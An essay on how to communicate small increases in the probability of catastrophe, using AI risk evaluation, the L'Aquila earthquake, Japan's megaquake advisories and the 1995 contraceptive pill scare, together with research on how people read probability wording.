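The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates as a basis for public policy, at least for human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only a few ways to persuade a sceptic. One is to count how often similar events, called a reference class, have happened, as insurers do with car accidents. Extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent AI.

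A forecaster could also rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, which leaves only personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while the median among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell who is right from a good record on other questions, because it doesn't show whether someone habitually overestimates very rare events.

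They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on these numbers, because they couldn't justify the restrictions to the people burdened by them. They don't object to private organisations using such forecasts, so an AI developer could accept their argument and still act on its evaluator's 0.3% estimate. The argument is also weaker for smaller catastrophes, because past epidemics, blackouts and cyberattacks provide some evidence of how likely such events are. Even the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons puts some limit on how likely those attacks can be.

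One reply is that even rough numbers are useful. Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events are useful in general and can inform policy. A number at least lets people see how far they disagree, which "significant risk" doesn't. But this hardly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who asked why anyone other than the forecaster should believe the number.

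A better objection, from a reader of their essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase it. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price puts the burden on those who dismiss the danger, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Each position is based on the harm from one kind of mistake, either restricting people needlessly or ignoring a real danger, and a sensible rule for acting would have to count both.

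The evaluator can also reply that an estimate of the change in risk may be better supported than an estimate of its level. In the blackout example, nobody knows whether attackers make ten serious attempts a year. If the true number is 1, the risk went from 0.01% to 0.03%, and if it is 100, from about 1% to 3%. The relative increase is threefold in every case, and it depends mainly on the one factor that the evaluator tested. Righetti's reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, offer some support for this. Their median estimates were 0.1% before the change in AI and 0.6% after it, a sixfold increase. That is close to Righetti's own increase, although their estimate of the risk after the change was 40% lower. The evidence is weak because the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's model and might have diverged more if they had started from scratch.

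This reply has two limits. If causes of the blackout that the chain leaves out made up half of the old risk, tripling the other half only doubles the total. The relative increase alone also can't show whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile, so it is most useful to people who have already decided how much precaution the old risk justified. If a government thought a 0.1% risk was enough to justify its present spending, the increase gives it a good reason to consider spending more.

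Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose. That choice seems less safe now than it did in 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. This weakens the case for preferring their lower estimates of extinction risk, though it doesn't show that those estimates are too low.

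### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs C and removes the whole risk of a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't should expect to lose pL on average. The precaution therefore pays when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L.

The right-hand side, C / L, is the cost-loss ratio. If the precaution removes only a fraction r of the risk, it is worth taking when p > C / (rL). Seismologists have used this kind of reasoning to analyse whether evacuating L'Aquila, Italy, would have been justified, and economists use related loss functions for debt crises.

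In the running example, p rises from 1/1000 to about 1/333. The increase changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 1/1000 and 1/333 of the loss. Cheaper ones were already worthwhile, and more expensive ones still aren't. If the blackout would cost $1 trillion, for instance, a precaution costing $500 million a year was already worthwhile before the new tests, and one costing $5 billion a year still isn't. One costing $2 billion a year has become worthwhile, provided it works completely. If it removed only half the risk, it would save $1.5 billion a year on average, which is less than it costs.

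Real precautions usually remove only part of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%. By these estimates, the two measures together would be worth up to 0.85% per year of the loss an epidemic would cause.

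The rule also works only if the loss is finite. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value, because it would prevent all future lives. Any precaution with some chance of working would then be worth taking, whether the risk was 0.1%, 0.3% or one in a billion. A small increase in risk would never change the decision, so there would be little point in reporting one.

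Among people whose possible loss is finite, a report of the increase is most useful to those whose cost-loss ratio lies between the old probability and the new one. The evaluator seldom knows who these people are, since a hospital and a software company would lose very different amounts in a long blackout. If the evaluator publishes the probability, each reader can compare it with their own ratio. If the evaluator issues a categorical alarm instead, the evaluator makes that choice for them, and for many it would be the wrong one.

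### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace applies the same arithmetic to wolves, arguing that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, it is worth responding to as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. That is the break-even point, because 99 false alarms and one real one take a hundred responses, which together are as bad as losing the flock. It corresponds to a 1% chance of a wolf at each alarm.

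One reader objected that the shepherd's neighbours have to respond too. A wolf attack may be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as responding to an alarm, but perhaps only ten times as bad for the neighbours. By the twentieth false alarm they will have stopped coming, so nobody will help on the twenty-first, when there may be a wolf.

Suppose each alarm has a 5% chance of being for a real wolf, and responding takes each person one unit of effort. Responding saves the shepherd an expected five units, but saves each neighbour only half a unit. The neighbours may therefore be right to stay at home even if they believe everything the shepherd tells them, and better evidence or a more careful apology for the last false alarm would not bring them back. The shepherd could compensate each neighbour with a little over half a unit for coming, which would leave everyone better off, or ask one of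 them to look before calling the rest.

AI developers may be in the neighbours' position. Suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer $2 billion and remove the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, of which the developer would bear $100 billion. The delay would be worth its cost to society if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.2%, but to the developer only if it were above 2%. At 0.3%, the developer could accept the evaluator's estimate and still release the model out of self-interest, so an evaluator who reports only to the developer is warning a party with less reason to delay than society as a whole.

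### Thresholds and cheap precautions

People should agree on the probability that will trigger a precaution before they see the estimate. Otherwise, those who would lose by the precaution have a reason to dispute the threshold when the estimate crosses it. Price describes such a dispute on the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, thought it was too cold to launch, and their managers at first agreed. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the seven crew members died the next day. NASA's management had put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. A minimum launch temperature that nobody could waive that night might have settled the disagreement, though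 an agreed limit on the estimated risk would not have.

Aviation authorities set their limits in advance. Murray and colleagues cite the American requirement that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI evaluators can't measure probabilities nearly as confidently, so it would be more practical to estimate beforehand roughly what risk each test result implies, and then tie each precaution to a result.

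There should be several thresholds, because a cheap precaution pays at a much lower probability than an expensive one. The following invented precautions are against the $1 trillion blackout:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks on who uses the model for hacking | $10 million | 5% | 0.02% |
| Spare equipment and rehearsed recovery plans | $400 million | 50% | 0.08% |
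| Rebuilding the links between office and control networks | $2 billion | 80% | 0.25% |
| Withdrawing the model | $50 billion | 100% | 5% |

Considered separately, the first two precautions are worthwhile at a risk of 0.1% a year, and the third becomes worthwhile when the risk rises to 0.3%. But the recovery plans would halve that risk to 0.15%. Rebuilding the links would then remove only 0.12 percentage points, worth $1.2 billion, and would no longer justify its cost. People who have already taken the cheap precautions may therefore be right not to take an expensive one when the risk increases.

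Further testing is often one of the cheapest responses, but its value depends on why the estimate rose. The evaluator in the earlier example estimated 0.3% because they saw a 90% chance that the risk was 0.1% and a 10% chance that it was 2.1%. At 0.3%, a $10 billion precaution that removed the risk would save $3 billion on average, so it would not be worthwhile. At 2.1%, it would save $21 billion on average, so it would be. A test that revealed the true risk would have a 10% chance of leading to a net gain of $11 billion, so it would be worth up to $1.1 billion. If the evaluator were already confident that the risk was 0.3%, the same test would be worth nothing for this decision because it would not change it.

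## Earthquakes: forecasting when the daily chance stays below one percent

Seismologists have a large advantage over AI evaluators because they can study past cases. They can use catalogues of many thousands of earthquakes, most of them tiny, to calculate how much more likely a large one has become. But the new probability is usually still very low, so officials face much the same decision as someone who learns that a yearly risk has risen from 0.1% to 0.3%. Italian officials handled that decision badly in 2009. Japan now follows a fixed public procedure, under which it issued three advisories between August 2024 and April 2026.

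### How a swarm becomes a probability

Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular way, known as the Gutenberg–Richter law. If N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in some area and period, then

log₁₀ N = a − bM.

Here a measures how active the area is, and b measures how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. When b is 1, a common value, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer.

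Earthquakes cluster because each one makes others more likely nearby. This effect is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the earthquake, so after ten days it is about a tenth as strong as after one day. The most widely used clustering model, ETAS (Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence), starts from a constant background rate and adds the effect of every recent earthquake, including those triggered by earlier ones. Forecasters run the model forward many times to estimate the chance of a large earthquake in the next day.

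A swarm of small earthquakes can make a large one many times more likely and still leave it very improbable. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues note in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (2016) that an earthquake typically has a few percent chance of setting off a larger one. Suppose the chance is 5% after an earthquake of magnitude 4.2. In most of those cases, the second earthquake would be only slightly larger. If the b value is 1, the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more is about 126 times smaller (10^2.1), or 0.04%. This is the total chance over the following days and weeks.

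### L'Aquila, 2009

At the start of 2009, small earthquakes began to shake the area around L'Aquila, a city of about 70,000 people in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. In late March he warned of a damaging earthquake at Sulmona, about 50 kilometres away. It did not happen, and the authorities accused him of spreading alarm.

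A magnitude 4.2 earthquake, the largest of the swarm, struck on 30 March. Seven experts met in L'Aquila the next day as part of Italy's Major Risks Commission. In a wiretapped phone call before the meeting, Guido Bertolaso, the head of the Civil Protection Department, had described it as a media operation to calm people. *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013) lists three main conclusions from the minutes: nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, the L'Aquila region has the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and a large earthquake in the short term was unlikely.

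Those conclusions were defensible, but the public heard a different message. Shortly before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that the swarm was discharging energy, that scientists considered this favourable, and that there was no danger. He also recommended a Montepulciano when the interviewer asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine.

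De Bernardinis was wrong that the swarm had reduced the risk of a large earthquake. The swarm had made one more likely, and it could not have released enough energy to prevent one, since it takes about 1,400 earthquakes of magnitude 4.2 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. According to the geology blog all-geo, the scientists took for granted that L'Aquila was always at risk, but most people, perhaps including De Bernardinis, did not realise that "no elevated risk" was different from "no risk".

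An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. A tremor of about magnitude 4 had struck a few hours earlier. Many residents usually went outdoors after a tremor, but relatives later testified that the official reassurance had persuaded some of the victims to stay inside.

On 22 October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and of causing injuries through negligence, and sentenced them to six years in prison. The judge held that they had assessed the risk superficially and given the public misleading reassurance, and that some people had died because they relied on it. Many people abroad mistakenly believed that the court had punished the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake.

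Italian officials then became much more willing to raise the alarm. The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* describes a night in 2013 when people in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, slept in cars and school shelters while staff emptied hospitals and care homes. Nothing happened, and everyone went home the next day. Franco Gabrielli, then head of the Civil Protection Department, called such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence".

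An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction because he had reassured the public by saying there was no danger, but cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015.

### Whether an evacuation would have been worth it

Gulia and colleagues later calculated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more within 20 kilometres of the eventual epicentre. From April 2005 to the end of 2008, the area had 297 earthquakes of magnitude 1.3 or more, or about 0.22 a day. With b at 1, about one in 100,000 of these should reach magnitude 6.3. That gives a daily chance of about 0.0002%, or one such earthquake every 1,200 years. (The paper prints 0.002%, but this seems to be a slip, since it would mean one about every 140 years and the paper itself gives 1,200.)

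The estimates for the last day before the earthquake were much higher:

| Basis of the forecast | Daily chance of magnitude 6.3 or more |
|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0.0002% |
| ETAS, two versions | 0.005% and 0.01% |
| The swarm's higher rate, with the usual mix of sizes | 0.01% |
| The swarm's higher rate and its own mix of sizes | 0.45% |

The large jump at the end comes from b, which fell to 0.66 in the last week of the swarm. This means that larger earthquakes made up an unusually high share of the total. At that value, about one earthquake in 2,000 should reach magnitude 6.3, fifty times the earlier share. The resulting probability of 0.45% is about two thousand times the long-term average, but the chance of no such earthquake that day was still more than 99%.

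Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi had already combined forecasts of this kind with a cost-benefit analysis in *When are mitigation actions warranted* (2010). They concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that the increase in risk at L'Aquila was too small to justify it, even for people in vulnerable buildings.

Gulia and colleagues valued a life at $1 million, and one of their estimates for the cost of evacuating a person was $50 a day. Under the cost-loss rule, evacuation is then worth its cost for anyone whose chance of dying in an earthquake that day is above 0.005%. If the chance of the earthquake is 0.01%, that includes only people who would have a greater than even chance of dying in it, and few buildings are that dangerous.

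If the chance of the earthquake is 0.45%, evacuation is worth its cost for anyone who would have more than about a 1.1% chance of dying if the earthquake happens. Using this forecast, Gulia and colleagues found that evacuating the weakest buildings, those of rough stone or mud brick, would have been worthwhile three days before the earthquake. Evacuating the whole city at $50 a person would still not have been worthwhile, because deaths from the earthquake equalled only about 0.4% of the city's population. Van Stiphout and colleagues' advice to concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil therefore still applies under the higher forecast.

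I wouldn't put much weight on the 0.45%, though. The researchers chose L'Aquila because they knew a large earthquake had followed, and they acknowledged that they would have to test the method on many other swarms, including ones with no large earthquake afterwards. In the quiet years before 2009, random changes in b had moved the forecast up and down about tenfold. An official using the method might have ordered many unnecessary evacuations before the 2009 earthquake.

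### The case for publishing forecasts all the time

After the earthquake, the Civil Protection Department appointed an international commission to advise it on forecasting. In its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the commission used "prediction" only for categorical statements and "forecast" for probabilistic ones. It found that no precursor, including radon, had yielded a successful method of short-term prediction. Forecasts were possible, and their probabilities could vary over orders of magnitude but typically stayed below 1% a day.

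The commission nevertheless recommended that an authoritative source give the public open access to short-term probabilities and update them regularly. It said seismologists should test their models on past earthquakes and then continue testing them on new ones. It also said governments should standardise their alert procedures and decide in advance what probability triggers each level of alert, based on costs and benefits, including less tangible benefits such as psychological preparedness.

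Publishing forecasts regularly could have helped at L'Aquila, even though no forecast from the standard models justified evacuation. If residents had seen the daily chance rise from 0.0002% towards 0.01%, an official would have found it harder to claim that the swarm was a good sign. Residents could also have decided for themselves whether to take simple precautions. Going outside for a few hours after a tremor costs much less than $50, and someone in an old stone house might reasonably do it at a probability far too low for the city to order an evacuation.

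Critics called this kind of forecasting ineffective, distracting and even dangerous. They feared that frequent forecasts would cause panic, or that people would tire of them and stop responding. *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (Seismological Society of America, 2014) summarises an editorial in which Jordan and three colleagues replied that the critics underestimated people's ability to recognise authoritative sources and make sensible decisions. They admitted that the uncertainties might be hard to explain, but thought that "not communicating is hardly an option". By then Italian seismologists had set up their country's first official forecasting system.

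The argument against staying silent is persuasive, because people will talk about a swarm whether or not seismologists do, and people like Giuliani will supply the forecasts. It is a weaker answer to Wang and Rogers's 2014 objection that people's preparedness shouldn't go up and down from week to week. The commission itself considered long-term forecasts the most important tool, since they guide building codes and the strengthening of old buildings, and nobody can strengthen a building in the few days that a short-term forecast covers.

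### Japan's advisories

Japan has tried these ideas on a national scale, with separate advisory systems for two stretches of its Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another and can cause earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. One system covers the Nankai Trough, off the southwest, and the other covers the coast from Hokkaido south past the Sanriku region.

| | Nankai Trough | Hokkaido and Sanriku |
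|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Magnitude 7.0 or more | Magnitude 7.0 or more |
| Usual chance of a megaquake in a week | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| Chance in the week after the trigger | About 0.4% | About 1% |
| Relative increase | About fourfold | About tenfold |
| Absolute increase | 0.3 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| Call for special caution ends | After one week | After one week |
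| Issued | August 2024 | December 2025 and April 2026 |

The usual weekly figure for Nankai is a rough conversion. The government puts the chance of a megaquake there within 30 years at 60% to 90% or higher, according to South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026). If the risk is constant over that period, 60% is about 0.06% a week and 90% is about 0.15%. The raised figures are higher than at L'Aquila mainly because a magnitude 7 earthquake is only about one unit of magnitude below the disaster officials fear.

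The Nankai system has two levels. Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025) explains that an earthquake between magnitude 7 and 8 triggers a "Megathrust Earthquake Attention" notice, and one of magnitude 8 or more triggers a "Megathrust Earthquake Alert". According to a Cabinet Office leaflet, an unusual slow slip between the plates, which residents would not feel, can also trigger the "Attention" notice. So far the government has used only this lower level.

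It did so for the first time on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. Officials asked people to carry on with daily life while checking evacuation routes, emergency supplies and how to contact their families. Many people found this confusing. Some towns closed their beaches, railways slowed or cancelled trains, and shops ran out of water. Jiji Press' *南海トラフ情報、発信検証へ 政府「過剰反応招いた」* (2024) reported an unusual number of hotel cancellations in at least six prefectures. Some officials thought the prime minister had added to the alarm by calling off a foreign trip at the last minute while asking the public to go ahead with their holidays.

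The government lifted its call for special caution at 5 p.m. on 15 August (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, 2024) because nothing unusual had happened and the chance of a second earthquake falls with time. It still asked people to remain prepared.

The economic cost is hard to judge. In late 2024, Ohtani and Hayashi wrote in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* that researchers still needed to establish the losses to tourism and other businesses. The possible benefit is easier to estimate roughly. A Nankai megaquake could cause more than 220 trillion yen ($1.5 trillion) of damage, so an extra 0.3 percentage points of risk adds about 660 billion yen to the expected loss. But most of that is damage to buildings and other property, which a week's notice does little to protect. If the precautions prevented 1% of the damage, they would be worth about 6.6 billion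 yen, plus the value of any lives saved.

### How people responded

A few days after the advisory ended, Ohtani and Hayashi surveyed people who had heard of it, and reported the answers of 2,800 of them in seven affected prefectures. About a quarter had done nothing. Similar shares had checked their food and fuel stocks (26.5%) or their emergency bags (23%), and 14.5% had bought extra food or fuel. Only about 5% had secured their furniture or moved to a safer part of the house to sleep, although both cost little and could save a life.

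About 30% recalled having thought that the chance of a large earthquake within the week was 50% or more, over a hundred times the official figure. In a survey a year earlier, more than 60% had believed that such an advisory would mean a chance that high. The drop may not be a real improvement, because the later respondents already knew that nothing had happened, and this may have altered their memories. A University of Tokyo survey conducted during the advisory week found that 30% expected a large earthquake and another 45% a smaller one, even though officials and the media had repeatedly explained that a megaquake would follow only once in several hundred such cases.

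These results partly support both sides of the argument about forecasting. Most people did not panic, and 74% wanted the government to issue the advisory again in similar circumstances, although more than half of that group also wanted better explanations beforehand. But for almost every precaution, respondents were less willing to take it next time than the previous year's respondents had been, whatever the stated probability. The share of households with stocks of food and water had risen by 10 to 12 percentage points since the earlier survey, though the deadly Noto earthquake of January 2024 may explain some of the increase.

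The figures also support Wang and Rogers's objection. In a year with one Nankai advisory, the risk is 0.4% during the advisory week and about 5% over the other 51 weeks combined. Someone who prepared only during advisories would be unprepared for more than 90% of the year's risk. The advisory is most useful if it prompts people to buy supplies and then keep them.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The "Attention" notice caused particular confusion because the guidelines contained little about it. Towns made different decisions about opening evacuation centres and cancelling events, and afterwards asked the national government for a standard list of measures. In July 2025 the government announced that it would revise the guidelines, with separate lists for residents, companies and local governments.

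The northern system began in December 2022 and was first used after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 8 December 2025. The Japan Meteorological Agency emphasised that it was reporting a relative increase in risk, not predicting an imminent earthquake, according to The Watchers (2025). The second advisory came on 20 April 2026, less than three hours after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake, and covered 182 municipalities. Nippon.com's *Earthquake Advisory* (2026) gave both the usual probability of 0.1% and the raised probability of 1%. Officials asked residents to be ready to evacuate quickly and to carry essentials such as cash, identification and medicines.

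No megaquake followed either advisory within the week. When officials lifted the April advisory, they warned that a major earthquake could still occur, according to Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). As with any warning of a small risk, the quiet weeks are almost no evidence of whether the 1% was correct.

In November 2026, after an earthquake injured 24 people in and around Aichi Prefecture, a Japanese expert panel concluded that the chance of a Nankai megaquake had not risen. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* quotes the panel's chairman, Naoshi Hirata, as saying that the Aichi earthquake "will not lead to" a megaquake, and immediately adding that this "does not mean a Nankai Trough earthquake will not happen". People in L'Aquila had needed to hear that second statement. Hirata's first statement was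 stronger than the panel's finding, which was only that it saw no sign of a raised risk.

### What AI evaluators could adopt

Much of Japan's procedure would work for AI. A developer could commit to publishing a new risk estimate whenever a model passes a specified test or attacks real computer systems, as Anthropic's models did during security tests. The developer would then have less room to decide, under commercial pressure, whether to report an incident. Each notice could give the usual probability, the new one and a short list of precautions for each audience, such as electricity companies and hospitals. The developer could also publish the remaining risk at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed.

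AI evaluators' probabilities would have a much weaker basis than earthquake forecasts. Japan's 1% comes from counting how often very large earthquakes have followed large ones, and AI evaluators have no such count. They also have no equivalent of the Gutenberg–Richter law, and do not know how many minor incidents to expect for each catastrophe or whether that ratio will change as models improve. Even at L'Aquila, where seismologists had hundreds of small earthquakes to measure, a change in the ratio of small to large earthquakes altered the forecast fiftyfold.

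An AI warning needs a date for reviewing the estimate, and it should stay in force until the evaluator has evidence that the risk has fallen, rather than end after a week like Japan's earthquake advisories. Japan can lift an advisory after a week because the effect of an earthquake fades. If a model has learned to attack power grids, the danger will last as long as people can use the model without adequate safeguards, and may grow as more people discover what it can do.

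## Wording the warning

A complete warning of a small increase in risk has eight parts: the event, the period, the old and new probabilities, the relative increase, a range, the reason for the change, a suggested action, and the date or finding that will end the warning. Each takes only a few words, but readers can seriously misread the warning if one is missing. They need the period to tell 0.3% a year from 0.3% a century, and the reason to tell whether the danger has grown or the evaluator has corrected an old mistake.

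American intelligence analysts already work under similar rules. *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015) requires them to explain how a major judgement differs from the one they published before and, where appropriate, to name indicators that would change it. An evaluator could use such an indicator to define when a warning lapses.

### The 1995 pill warning

On 19 October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones desogestrel or gestodene, carried twice the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. Four days later the government's Chief Medical Officer defended the warning. Calman (1995), in *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, repeated the phrase "twice the risk" and said that the risks of all contraceptive pills were small, but not how small.

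Hansard (1996), the record of proceedings in Parliament, gives the government's estimates as about 15 cases a year per 100,000 women on one of the older pills and about 30 on the newer ones. The risk was therefore twice as high on the newer pills, an absolute increase of 0.015 percentage points a year. Pregnancy was riskier than either type of pill. EMA (2001), the European medicines regulator, put the risk at 60 cases per 100,000 pregnancies, compared with 5 to 10 a year per 100,000 women who don't take the pill. A woman who switched from a newer pill to an older one would halve her risk, but if she stopped taking the pill and became pregnant, she would roughly double it.

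Many women seem to have become pregnant because of the warning. *Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) compared conceptions just before and just after the announcement. Over five months, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6 to 7%, mostly among women who were under 25 or poorer. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year. The estimate came from Ann Furedi, who ran a charity that had criticised the warning. She told The Independent that nobody could "categorically prove" the connection, though she saw no other convincing explanation.

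It is less clear how many women gave up the pill. Stewart-Brown (1996), in *The risks of telling all*, mentions a Bristol survey in which 12% stopped immediately. An official study reported by The Independent suggested that 5% of users may have stopped. But *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that the share of users with no prescription for any pill six months later was the same as in the previous year. Most of the change was from newer pills to older ones. These findings are compatible if many women stopped only briefly, or made mistakes while changing pills. The 1997 paper recommended telling women in any future scare about the risk of pregnancy if they switch incorrectly.

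Gigerenzer believes there would have been no such panic if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. This is plausible, but Stewart-Brown recalls that the committee did announce absolute rates. If she is right, journalists had those rates and led with the doubling anyway. (The rate she gives for the newer pills, 1.5 per 10,000, is the official estimate for the older ones, so even a specialist could confuse the two.) Clear instructions might have helped as much as clearer numbers. Calman advised women to finish their current course and see a doctor before changing pills, but broadcasters had the story before all the doctors had received their letters.

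The doubling of risk was probably real. Hollander, in *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link*, reports that an analysis of a large British database found the higher risk again, although Del Bono and colleagues wrote that later evidence had disproved the doubling. According to *A Tale as Old as Time*, a review of concerns about contraception, three major studies without industry sponsorship had found the higher risk by the end of 1998, and three sponsored ones had not.

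The absolute figures have changed more than the ratio since 1995. On the most pessimistic reading of the research, The Conversation's *Don't panic about the pill* put the yearly risk at 5 to 8 per 10,000 women on older pills and 9 to 14 on newer ones. These figures are three to five times the 1995 estimates, but the newer pills still carry a little less than twice the risk of the older ones. Anyone who had published only the absolute figures would have had to correct them heavily, but publishing only the ratio would have frightened people without telling them how large the risk was.

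### When a tiny figure hides a large loss

Reassurance can also go too far. *Pill scare*, a retrospective article in a medical journal, recommends reassuring women because "the absolute risk is infinitely small". The risk to one woman is small, but more than four million women in France were taking combined pills each day. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* attributed 1,167 clots and nine premature deaths a year in France to the newer types. A risk that one woman could reasonably ignore therefore still needed the health ministry's attention.

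France had its own pill scare in 2012 and 2013. The drug bulletin Prescrire had reported warnings about these pills since 1996. It wrote that women's choice of contraception changed profoundly after the scare, "with rapidly measurable health benefits". Alarming coverage can evidently do good when people respond by choosing a safer alternative.

The blackout in the running example would cost $1 trillion. Raising its probability by 0.2 percentage points adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss, or less than $7 per person in a country of 300 million. A warning that gave only the $7 figure, or only "3 in 1,000", would mislead a government about how much it might be worth spending.

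### Experiments with numbers and words

Even doctors misread relative changes in risk. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand the claim that mammography reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%. Most of that third thought screening would save 250 women in every 1,000, when the best estimate was about 1 in 1,000.

The usual remedy is to use natural frequencies, which are counts out of a group, such as "3 out of 1,000". *Public understanding and scientific uncertainty* (Demichelis and Ongaro, 2024) reviews experiments in which people reasoned better with these than with percentages, because the original level of risk stays visible. The article also shows how percentages can go wrong, since it prints the difference between 16 and 13 cases per 1,000 as 0.033% instead of 0.3 percentage points.

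Natural frequencies work best with a fixed denominator. A rise from "1 in 1,000" to "1 in 333" is awkward because the second number falls as the risk rises. Switching the denominator and writing "30 in 10,000" would make the increase look too large, since people tend to judge 100 in 1,000 as more likely than 1 in 10. Medsafe (1998), New Zealand's medicines regulator, avoided both problems when it reported the studies of contraceptive pills. For one study it listed 3.9 cases per 100,000 women a year among non-users, 10.3 on older pills and 21 on newer ones, with the adjusted risk ratio in the same table. Comparing users with non-users shows how much a woman could lower her risk by stopping the pill, which a comparison with lightning would not.

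The choice of period also affects how serious a risk seems. Demichelis and Ongaro cite evidence that a daily risk feels closer than a yearly one, but that "3,650 people a year" seems worse than "10 people a day" because the number is bigger. In the running example, stating the risk over a decade would turn 0.1% and 0.3% into about 1% and 3%, which are easier to grasp. But that assumes the risk stays constant for ten years, which is doubtful for AI, so the evaluator should probably use one year in every report.

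Phrases that convey the same probability can still affect readers differently. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 British residents took both "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" to mean roughly 20%. But when completing a sentence about a possible flood, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". Participants also more often thought that a scientist disagreed with other scientists when the scientist said "unlikely" (48%) than when the scientist said "a small possibility" (22%).

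Another of these experiments tested statements by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on 802 people:

| Wording about 3 °C of warming | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 42 |
| "A small probability" | 59 |
| "A 10–33% probability" | 62 |
| "Likely" that warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 |

The wording made no clear difference to how worried these participants were, but it may affect what people do. In a role-playing experiment in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020), players made more cautious decisions when they read positive phrases such as "a small probability".

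The evidence concerns probabilities far above 0.3%. The effect on perceived agreement also weakened when a forecast was more extreme than participants expected, as a forecast of catastrophe usually would be. Still, the evaluator loses nothing by writing "a 0.3% chance that" instead of "very unlikely".

### Whether to hide the starting level

Demichelis and Ongaro doubt that natural frequencies help much with very improbable, very severe events. People give too much weight to small probabilities but ignore those below some personal threshold. Someone told that a risk has risen from 1 to 3 in 1,000 may treat both numbers as zero. A message that the risk has tripled could prompt more action because it hides how low the risk was. For such events, therefore, the usual advice to emphasise absolute risk "could be reversed".

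They raise this possibility based on earlier research but did not test it. It may well be right about behaviour, but it is poor advice for an evaluator, because readers who later discovered how low the risk had been would have good reason to ignore the next warning. The evaluator can instead keep the absolute figures and add the size of the loss and something easy to do about it.

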